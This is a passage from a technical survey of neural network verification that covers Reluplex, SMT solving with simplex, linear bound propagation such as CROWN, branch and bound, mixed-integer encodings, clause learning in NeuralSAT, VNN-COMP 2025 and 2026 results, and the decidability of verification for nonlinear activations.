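*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant for equations with bounds. A system of linear equations with right-hand sides of 0 has no solution within its bounds exactly when some combination of the equations has a left-hand side whose largest possible value within those bounds is negative. For example, the left-hand side of the combination x1 + d1 + d2 − r3 − y = 0 is at most 1 − (1 + δ) = −δ. The multipliers used to form the combination can also serve as a proof that other programs can check, which a later section covers.

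Short explanations make the search much faster. A learned clause involving the phases of k ReLUs excludes one in 2^k of all phase combinations, so a clause with three phases excludes an eighth of them and a clause with thirty excludes about a billionth. Dutertre and de Moura's new method always produces minimal explanations, meaning that leaving out any constraint would remove the contradiction. They report dramatic improvements when they moved from a solver without minimal explanations to solvers with them.

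### Why networks are slow for general solvers

The Boolean part of a network query barely constrains the ReLU phases. Each ReLU has its own two clauses, and the clauses of different ReLUs share no variables. In the Boolean part, fixing the phase of one ReLU therefore implies nothing about any other until the solver learns a clause that connects them. For an ACAS Xu network, all 2^300 phase combinations satisfy the initial clauses, so the solver has to find every connection between ReLUs through arithmetic.

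The arithmetic also helps little early in the search. Until the SAT solver has chosen a phase for a ReLU, nothing in the encoding links its output r to its input z, so r can take any value. In the running example, choosing r1 = 0 leaves y = r2 − r3 with r2 and r3 unrestricted, so y can still take any value. A contradiction usually appears only after the solver has chosen phases for most of the ReLUs that affect the output. In a fully connected network, that can be nearly all of the ReLUs, and the explanation of the contradiction can include about as many phases. The relaxations described in the next section address this by constraining r before its phase is known.

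The linear algebra is slow too. SMT solvers compute with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, notes that this works well on typical program analysis problems, whose inequalities are sparse and have small coefficients, but is slow on denser problems. Networks are dense, since each ReLU in the later layers of an ACAS Xu network receives a weighted sum of 50 values. The weights also have many digits, and each pivot multiplies and divides such numbers throughout the table. Each check may need many pivots. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* attributes slow convergence on some problems to repairing one variable at a time, without measuring whether the constraints as a whole are closer to being satisfied.

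Before 2017, researchers had verified only very small networks with complete methods. Katz and colleagues mention dedicated tools that handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Reluplex

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex". Katz and colleagues added the ReLU to the theory itself, as a relation between two variables that the theory solver must satisfy along with the linear equations, instead of turning each ReLU into a disjunction for the SAT solver.

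Each ReLU has a pair of variables, z and r in the running example. Katz and colleagues call z the backward-facing variable and r the forward-facing one. The only permanent bound on the pair is r ≥ 0.

The simplex method already allows a variable to be out of bounds for a while and then repairs it. Reluplex extends this tolerance to ReLUs, so at any moment some pairs may violate r = max(z, 0). The solver first repairs all bounds with ordinary pivots, and then turns to a violated pair, for which it has these rules:

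- **Update the backward variable:** if r is at least 0 and z is nonbasic, set z to the value of r.
- **Update the forward variable:** if r is nonbasic, set r to max(z, 0).
- **Pivot for a ReLU:** if the variable to be changed is basic, first exchange it with a nonbasic one.
- **Split:** if z can still be both negative and positive, create one subproblem with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.

A repair may push another variable out of bounds or break another ReLU, and the solver then repairs that one. It answers "sat" when all the bounds and ReLU pairs hold at the same time.

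In the running example, suppose the query requires an output of at least 0.95, which is enough to refute Property B. The equations are z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2, z3 = −x2 and y = r1 + r2 − r3, and every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too low. The solver pivots it with r1 and sets y = 0.95, which makes r1 = 0.95.
2. All bounds hold, but the first pair is broken, since z1 = 0 and r1 = 0.95. The solver pivots z1 with x1 and sets z1 = 0.95, which makes x1 = 0.95.
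3. All bounds and all three pairs now hold, so (0.95, 0) is a counterexample.

The solver never had to choose a phase. Katz and colleagues note the same about their example, a network with two ReLUs for which three rounds of pivots and updates lead to a solution without a split.

Repairs alone can't prove that there is no solution. Suppose the query requires an output of at least 1.1, which is impossible on the unit square. The solver might set r1 = 1.1 and then z1 = 1.1, but this pushes x1 to 1.1, which is out of bounds. Moving x1 back to 1 makes z1 = 1 and breaks the pair again. The solver lowers r1 to 1, and r2 has to rise to 0.1 to keep the output at 1.1. Repairing the second pair raises x2 to 0.1, which lowers z1 to 0.9 and breaks the first pair. Lowering r1 to 0.9 then raises r2 to 0.2, and the process continues in steps of 0.1.

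Katz and colleagues deal with this by counting the repairs to each pair and splitting on a pair when its count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. In the example, the solver soon splits on the first ReLU. Both subproblems are unsatisfiable for the same reasons as in Property A, so the query is unsatisfiable too.

Splitting after a limited number of repairs also guarantees that the procedure ends. In the worst case, the solver splits on every ReLU and solves an ordinary linear program in each branch, as in the naive method. Ideally, most ReLUs never reach the repair limit.

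### Bound tightening and other savings

A ReLU needs no split if its input can't change sign, and Reluplex looks for such ReLUs all the time. From any equation in the table it can compute a new upper bound for the variable on the left by taking the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. The lower bound works the other way round. On the unit square this gives

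- −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, so the first ReLU can have either phase
- 0 ≤ z2 ≤ 1, so the second is always active
- −1 ≤ z3 ≤ 0, so the third is always inactive

Tightening has a larger effect in deeper networks, because fixing one ReLU narrows the bounds on the next layer, which may fix more ReLUs there. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening had fixed all the others. Ordinary simplex solvers use this technique sparingly because it takes time. In Reluplex, however, each fixed ReLU can halve the remaining search. Katz and colleagues therefore tightened one variable's bounds after every pivot, and tightened bounds using all the equations once every few thousand pivots.

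If tightening leaves a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, the current branch is contradictory. The solver then traces which split caused the contradiction. For example, if there are eight nested splits and the conflict depends only on the first five, the solver can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together. SAT solvers use the same kind of conflict analysis to learn clauses.

A large network can require millions of pivots, so floating-point rounding errors can build up. Every 5,000 pivots, the implementation measured the accumulated error by putting the current values into the original equations. If the error exceeded one millionth, it rebuilt the table from the original one with a much shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

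### The 2017 experiments

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs that can also handle variables restricted to 0 and 1. They used two ACAS Xu networks and eight queries, each to check whether a certain output can reach a certain value, and gave each solver four hours per query.

| Solver | Solved (of 8) | Times for solved queries |
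|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The Reluplex paper attributes the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid case splits, but timed out whenever it needed them.

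The comparison is limited because all eight queries were satisfiable, so it tested the search for counterexamples but not the ability to prove that none exist. Reluplex is well suited to that search because its repairs can reach a solution without any splits. The comparison also used a weak encoding for Gurobi, in which a very large constant M switched each ReLU's constraints on and off, leaving undecided ReLUs almost unrestricted. Constants computed from each neuron's actual bounds would have constrained them more tightly.

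The main experiment covered the ten specifications for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the total solving time over all networks for which Reluplex gave an answer. The last column gives the average maximum depth of nested splits in the search.

| Specification | Networks | Result | Total hours | Nested splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 47 |
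| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 | 55 (proved), 44 (refuted) |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 | 22 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 | 21 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 46 |
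| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 | 69 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 48 |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 49 |

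Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and specification. The depth of nested splits stayed far below 300, the number of ReLUs in each network, so the solver left most ReLUs unsplit on every branch. For the first specification, it made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 per network.

The size of the input region seems to matter a great deal. Specifications 3 and 4, which restrict the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the angle to the intruder to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, took about 11 and 5 minutes per network. Specification 7, the only one that got no answer, allows every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and all speeds in the normal range. In a small region, more ReLUs have a fixed phase from the start.

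The counterexample for specification 8 showed a real fault in the network, whose advice differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

The local robustness tests show the effect of region size more directly. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five input points with five values of δ (here the largest allowed change to each input, not the infinitesimal). Reluplex proved 19 of the 25 specifications and refuted 6. At one input point it took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. At another it proved robustness for 0.025 and found a counterexample for 0.05, so a user can narrow down the largest safe δ by repeatedly halving the interval between them. Global robustness requires two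 copies of the network, and Reluplex could verify it only on small networks.

The Reluplex paper described its networks as an order of magnitude larger than any verified by earlier methods. But a single specification for a network of 300 ReLUs could take two days to check, and each new network or region had to be checked from scratch.

### General SMT solvers today

General solvers for linear arithmetic still work much as they did in 2006. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) presents primo, a new solver that AI agents wrote under human supervision without looking at the source code of existing solvers. It uses DPLL(T), Dutertre and de Moura's simplex method and symbolic infinitesimals. Its improvements are mostly in details, such as preferring pivots that keep the equations short and storing small fractions in machine integers. After automatic tuning, primo beat OpenSMT and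 Yices, the two best solvers for this logic in the 2026 SMT competition. Its score, which combines running time with a penalty for unsolved problems, was 13% better than OpenSMT's. The test problems came from the general SMT-LIB collection, so the result doesn't show how any of these solvers would perform on neural networks.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on networks. It uses OpenSMT2 to explain a network's decisions. The solver first proves that the network can't give a particular input a different label, then extracts from the proof a formula that describes a whole region with the same label. The first step is easy because a fixed input determines the phase of every ReLU. Together the two steps took about 0.04 seconds for a network with 50 ReLUs and 13 inputs, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for one with 40 ReLUs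 in three layers, and about 10 seconds for a digit classifier with 200 ReLUs and 784 inputs.

The researchers then tried to simplify the formulas by removing unnecessary conditions, which requires the solver to prove the label again with the formula as the pre-condition. This is an ordinary verification query over a region. The average time stayed below 1 second for the 50-ReLU network but rose to between 8 and 35 seconds for the three-layer network when the formulas covered more than the sample itself. For the digit classifier, the solver failed to process 50 samples within two hours, except when the formula still fixed every input. The regions come from the proofs, not from a user's requirements, so the times are only a rough guide. They suggest that a general solver can handle a few dozen ReLUs but has trouble with a few hundred when the inputs can vary.

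Researchers have therefore kept the two-part structure of DPLL(T) but changed what each part does. Isac and colleagues connect the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, a specialised network verifier that replaces the theory solver. The Boolean variables stand only for ReLU phases, and Marabou handles all the other constraints internally. Whenever Marabou proves that a branch has no solution, their program PICID analyses the proof to find which phase choices it used and builds a learned clause from them. They report that PICID significantly outperforms an SMT solver that produces proofs in the same format.

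This design moves most of the work from the SAT solver to the verifier. According to *Cubing for Tuning* (2025), Marabou reasons so extensively at each step of the search that its search tree grows much more slowly than a SAT solver's. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the entrants in the 2026 competition, also combines clause learning with a theory solver built for networks. Its theory solver computes bounds from a relaxation of the network, the technique that the fastest complete verifiers now use.

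## Solving ReLU queries with bounds and branching

The fastest verifiers today decide the same existential formula as an SMT solver, but they compute bounds on the network's output first and split on ReLU phases only if the bounds don't settle the query. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition compute linear bounds on GPUs and combine them with a search method called branch and bound.

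### Interval bounds

The simplest bounds are ranges. Given a range for every input, a verifier computes a range from l to u for the value that each ReLU receives, with the same arithmetic that Reluplex uses to tighten bounds. The ReLU's output then lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and these output ranges become the input ranges of the next layer.

A ReLU is unfixed, or "unstable" in most papers, if its input range includes both negative and positive values. In the running example over the unit square, only the first ReLU is unfixed, which leaves y = r1 + x2.

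Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, but they ignore dependencies between neurons' values. In the running example they allow an output of 2, although r1 and x2 can't both be 1. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, so they fix the phase of fewer ReLUs in the later layers.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation links the output r of an unfixed ReLU to its input z:

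- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

The third condition keeps the output on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three conditions describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Since all three are linear, replacing each unfixed ReLU with its triangle turns a query without other alternatives into a single linear program. This program covers all the network's behaviour, so an "unsat" answer remains valid.

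For the first ReLU of the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so r1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The output then satisfies

y = r1 + x2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This proves that the output is at most 1.5 on the unit square, but it doesn't prove Property A, which requires at most 1. The relaxed query for Property A has the solution x1 = x2 = 1, r1 = 0.5 and y = 1.5, but the real network outputs 1 at that input. The error arises because, at z1 = 0, the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5.

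One case split on the first ReLU closes the gap, since the output is then exactly x2 or x1.

### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every subproblem is slow on large networks. CROWN, a method from 2018, uses the same lines but avoids the linear program by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs, here y = r1 + r2 − r3.
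2. For an upper bound, replace each ReLU output that has a positive weight with its upper line and each one that has a negative weight with a lower line. Replace fixed ReLUs exactly.
3. Write the ReLU inputs in terms of the previous layer, and repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range gives the largest value.

In the running example, step 3 gives y ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, and step 4 again gives an upper bound of 1.5. Applying the same procedure to each hidden neuron instead of the output gives the l and u used in the triangles. Every step consists of matrix operations, so GPUs can process many subproblems at once.

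The lower line can be any r ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the specification. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never below x1. Then

y − x1 = r1 + x2 − x1 ≥ α(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1 = (1 − α)(x2 − x1)

On the unit square the right-hand side can be as low as −(1 − α), so only α = 1 gives the bound of 0 that proves the claim. To prove that the output is never below x2, we need to show that y − x2 = r1 is never negative. The lower bound α(x1 − x2) on r1 can be as low as −α, so only α = 0 works. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes for each query by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting the slopes at any time without losing soundness.

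Even the best slopes leave a gap, because each triangle describes one ReLU in isolation. For two inputs a and b between −1 and 1, let r = ReLU(a + b) and s = ReLU(a − b). The triangles give r + s ≤ a + 2, which allows values up to 3, but the real maximum is 2. The joint condition r + s ≤ a + 1 gives this maximum exactly. It holds at the four corners of the square, and therefore everywhere in it, because r + s is a convex function of a and b.

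Computing joint conditions for all neurons is slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons, chosen by the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. Added to the verifier Marabou, their method solved 49% more robustness queries on handwritten digits and took 17% less time.

### Branch and bound

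If the bounds leave a query open, branch and bound divides it into smaller ones:

1. **Attack.** Search for a counterexample with a fast method such as gradient ascent on the violation. Any success is a real counterexample, because the attack runs the actual network.
2. **Bound.** Compute bounds for the current subproblem. If they rule out the negated post-condition, close the subproblem.
3. **Branch.** Otherwise, pick an unfixed ReLU and create two subproblems, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. Return to step 2 for each.

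The answer is "unsat" when no subproblem remains open. Each split replaces a ReLU's triangle relaxation with an exact line and, as in Reluplex, may fix the phases of more ReLUs in later layers. The choice of which ReLU to split matters a great deal, so some verifiers quickly estimate how much each possible split would improve the output bound.

Full splitting makes the method complete, as it does for Reluplex. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the branch contains no triangle relaxations and is a linear program that a solver can solve exactly.

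This argument requires the bounds to use the conditions z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, which plain CROWN does not use. For example, suppose a verifier is checking that the output y is never below x1 and has split on the first ReLU. In the inactive branch, y − x1 = x2 − x1, whose minimum on the unit square is −1 at (1, 0), a point that belongs to the active branch. A verifier that did not use the condition z ≤ 0 could not prove the claim, because no ReLU is left to split.

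β-CROWN adds each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β of at least 0. In the inactive branch x1 − x2 is at most 0, so adding β(x1 − x2) can only lower the expression:

y − x1 ≥ x2 − x1 + β(x1 − x2)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, which proves the claim. The multipliers have the same role as those in Farkas' lemma, and the best choice gives the exact optimum of the linear program. β-CROWN also searches for them by gradient ascent.

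When a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Input splitting works well when a specification holds with some margin, but it isn't complete by itself. For Property A, the square of side h in the corner at (1, 1) has an upper bound of 1 + h/2, so halving the squares never proves that the output is at most 1. Halving each side six times is enough to prove that it is at most 1.01.

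### The mixed-integer encoding

A query can also go to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, give the standard encoding of an unfixed ReLU, with a variable q that is 0 or 1:

- r ≥ z and r ≥ 0
- r ≤ z + M(1 − q)
- r ≤ M · q

The constant M is the largest absolute value that the bounds l and u allow for z. If q = 1, the conditions force r = z and z ≥ 0. If q = 0, they force r = 0 and z ≤ 0. The encoding therefore has the same solutions as the disjunction of the two phases.

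The solver starts by allowing q to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. In the running example M = 1, and adding the two upper conditions gives 2·r1 ≤ z1 + 1, the upper line of the triangle, so the search also starts with the bound of 1.5. Setting q to 0 or 1 is the case split. With M = 1,000 the encoding would still be correct, but the first bound on the output would be 501. This looser bound is why the big-M encoding in the 2017 Reluplex comparison put Gurobi at a disadvantage.

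Most encodings need one such variable for each unfixed ReLU, but some ReLUs don't need any. In the running example, a solver that minimizes the output y = r1 + x2 lowers r1 until it reaches the larger of 0 and z1, which is exactly the ReLU's value. The solver needs q only when maximizing y, to stop r1 from rising above that value.

In the last hidden layer, the sign of each ReLU's output weight determines which case applies. Xu and colleagues show that about half of the variables in that layer can be eliminated, and that this method doesn't extend to earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier LayerABS therefore computes bounds layer by layer, treating each layer in turn as the last. They report timeout rates up to 53% lower than Marabou's and up to 40% lower than β-CROWN's.

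### Clause learning over ReLU phases

SMT ideas were part of this field from the start. Rüdiger Ehlers's Planet (2017) combined the triangle relaxation with a search over phases. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue that Planet and Reluplex gave up much of the benefit of SMT solving because they handled the ReLU disjunctions inside the theory solver, which left the Boolean part with little to learn from.

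Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, added relaxations to that design and can split the input region. In the 2023 experiments by Duong and colleagues, Marabou's 2021 version solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances but reported errors on the larger image networks. Version 2.0 followed in 2024, and Marabou came fourth in that year's competition. It was not ranked in 2025 or 2026.

NeuralSAT, a verifier by Duong and colleagues, again leaves the choice of ReLU phases to the SAT solver, using one Boolean variable per ReLU. The theory solver checks the chosen phases with a linear program, computes output bounds with linear bound propagation, and reports any other phases that the bounds imply. A conflict becomes a learned clause, as in an ordinary SMT solver.

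Duong and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two ReLUs:

x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1), x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The specification is that x5 ≤ 0 when x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. NeuralSAT proves it in four rounds:

1. The first bound is x5 ≤ 1, which is inconclusive. The solver guesses that x4 is inactive.
2. The bound drops to x5 ≤ −1, which contradicts x5 > 0. The solver learns that x4 must be active.
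3. Now x1 + x2 > 1, so x2 must be positive. The input of x3 is then at least 0.5, so x3 must be active too. The bound is x5 ≤ 0.5, still inconclusive.
4. With both phases fixed, the linear program has no solution. No guess remains to undo, so the answer is "unsat".

The solver guessed only one phase and got the other from the bounds. NeuralSAT also restarts its search if it takes too long, changing the order of guesses but keeping all the learned clauses.

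### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Users often run many similar queries on one network, for example to find the largest δ for which it is locally robust. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the phase combinations that one query rules out and reuse them in later ones.

This is sound if the later query refines the earlier one, meaning that the network is the same and the later input region and set of bad outputs lie inside the earlier ones. Every solution of the later query then also solves the earlier query, so a combination without solutions in the earlier query has none in the later one. A combination without solutions in the later query may still have solutions in the earlier one. In the running example, the third ReLU can't be strictly active on the unit square or on any smaller square inside it, but it can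 be on a region that includes x2 = −1.

In a search for the largest δ, a query can therefore inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger δ. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, with a SAT solver that checks every subproblem against the inherited conflicts. They tested three tasks:

- **Largest δ for 1,000 digit images:** the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images for which the search finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
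- **Repeated input splitting for spacecraft control certificates:** the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. Marabou solved all 491 queries instead of 489.
- **Finding a small set of pixels that determines a traffic sign's label:** the final sets were almost the same size, 844 pixels instead of 849 on average, but the search got to small sets sooner.

The gains depend on how often queries refine each other. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 control queries that Marabou had solved without input splitting. They also left out the 930 of 1,000 traffic sign images that had produced no reusable conflicts. The average gain over all queries would therefore be smaller.

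### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition runs all tools on rented machines of equal price, and the organisers subtract each tool's start-up time from its running time. Any correct answer within the time limit counts the same, regardless of speed. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. The regular track included 24 of these benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, and each needed votes from at least half of the participants.

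The table shows the regular track, including three of its benchmarks. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that the organisers use as a baseline.

| Place | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Solved (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu (of 186) | sat_relu (of 100) | VGGNet16 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 186 | 100 | 18 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 186 | 100 | 16 |
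| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 186 | 89 | 15 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 183 | 100 | 15 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 92 | 65 | – |

α,β-CROWN has now won every year since 2021. It also won the extended track with all 600 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. PyRAT tracks sets of values in the form of zonotopes (symmetric convex shapes) and splits either inputs or ReLUs, depending on the network.

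NeuralSAT ranked lower than usual partly because of penalties. It gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on one benchmark, and scored zero on the two benchmarks where these occurred. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866, enough for third place.

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. From their order in the results list, these appear to be the first specification on each of the 45 networks, for which Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per proof in 2017. Hardware has also improved since then, and the networks have five inputs, which makes them well suited to input splitting.

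The sat_relu benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, much like the reduction in the NP-hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses, which gives up to 700 ReLUs, and the organisers know the correct answers in advance. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Two others found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable instances, which fits the difference between NP and coNP. SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so the results don't show that the tools have overcome worst-case hardness.

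VGGNet16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications. Some let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values vary slightly.

Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On a standard image benchmark with 200 instances, however, ACT solved only 49 and α,β-CROWN solved 160. Under the rules, a proof counts unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the transformer benchmark's designers had removed almost all instances with counterexamples that an attack could find. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, so it is unclear whether ACT's result is a real advance.

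### Does clause learning beat plain branching?

SuperSimple tries an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much branching contributes. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but it suggests that attacks find most counterexamples and that most proofs need branching.

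The evidence for clause learning is weaker. In 2023 Duong and colleagues ran NeuralSAT on 60 difficult image queries with and without restarts. Restarts raised the number of proofs from 38 to 58 and reduced the median number of guesses by 9%. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only the effect of restarts. Duong and colleagues argue that a restart without learned clauses would only change the order of the search, which makes the result indirect evidence for learning. But α,β-CROWN proved all 60 without that kind of clause learning.

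They also report that the learned clauses were short, averaging 16 phases in a network of 62,464 ReLUs. A clause of that length excludes a huge number of phase combinations but only one in 65,536 of the total, so a verifier still needs many clauses or good bounds.

*NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) compares a newer version of the solver with α,β-CROWN on the 2024 competition benchmarks. NeuralSAT solved 2,277 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 2,280. The developers of α,β-CROWN had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved only 113 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. This suggests that NeuralSAT is easier to use, but not necessarily that clause learning helps. The newer version's largest gains over its predecessor came from saving memory on networks with many outputs and from using mixed-integer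 programming on small networks.

On the hardest image benchmark of 2026, NeuralSAT solved 20 of 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. Even on sat_relu, where learning from Boolean structure should help most, three tools without a clause-learning SAT solver matched NeuralSAT's perfect result.

The two approaches are also becoming more alike. α,β-CROWN derives extra linear constraints from its search, and these can express the same facts as learned clauses. For example, if two ReLUs can't both be active, their mixed-integer variables satisfy q1 + q2 ≤ 1. Such a constraint can tighten the bounds before the verifier has split on either ReLU. NeuralSAT now explores many branches in parallel. The conflict-reuse experiments show the clearest measured gain from learned conflicts, but only for sequences of related queries.

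### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved every specification in the VGGNet16 benchmark. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. The size of the input region and the number of unfixed ReLUs matter more. For example, the relusplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unfixed ReLUs, which makes the same specification harder to prove.

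Training can make networks easier to verify, but some cases remain difficult. Another 2026 benchmark used six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness specifications, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of those for the hardest network.

Many networks in control and monitoring are within this range. The competition includes networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, and seven tools solved all 62 instances. Large language models are far outside this range. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

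The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by verifying only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances. Each proof covers a box of these lists around a sentence and its rephrasings. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which determines whether another rephrasing falls inside the box.

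## Sigmoid, tanh and polynomial networks: nonlinear real arithmetic

Linear real arithmetic can express a network exactly only if its activation functions are piecewise linear. Other activation functions need a richer theory, and for some, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide every query.

| Activation functions | What the query contains | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, step functions | linear constraints | decidable, in NP |
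| z² and other nonlinear polynomials | products of variables | decidable, ∃ℝ-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softmax | exponentials and products | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds, otherwise open |
| Sine, with products and unlimited inputs | sines and products | undecidable |

### Polynomial activations

A neuron with the activation z² adds the constraint r = z · z to the query. Squares are enough to multiply any two values, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. Higher powers also work, because they can be used to compute squares. For example, (z + 1)³ − z³ = 3z² + 3z + 1, and subtracting 3z + 1 leaves 3z². Queries on such networks can therefore express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

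The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether such a system has a real solution, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that translate into it in polynomial time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* restates a theorem by Adrian Wurm. If a network may also contain neurons that pass their input on unchanged, verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation, and still ∃ℝ-hard if the activation matches such a polynomial only on one interval. An interval is enough because the existential theory of the reals stays ∃ℝ-complete when every variable lies between 1/2 and 2 and every constraint has the form a + b = c or a · b = 1, as Wurm (2026) recalls in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

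These queries are decidable by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, which *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) states precisely. There is an algorithm that decides the truth of every sentence built from polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, logical connectives, and quantifiers over the reals, including alternating quantifiers.

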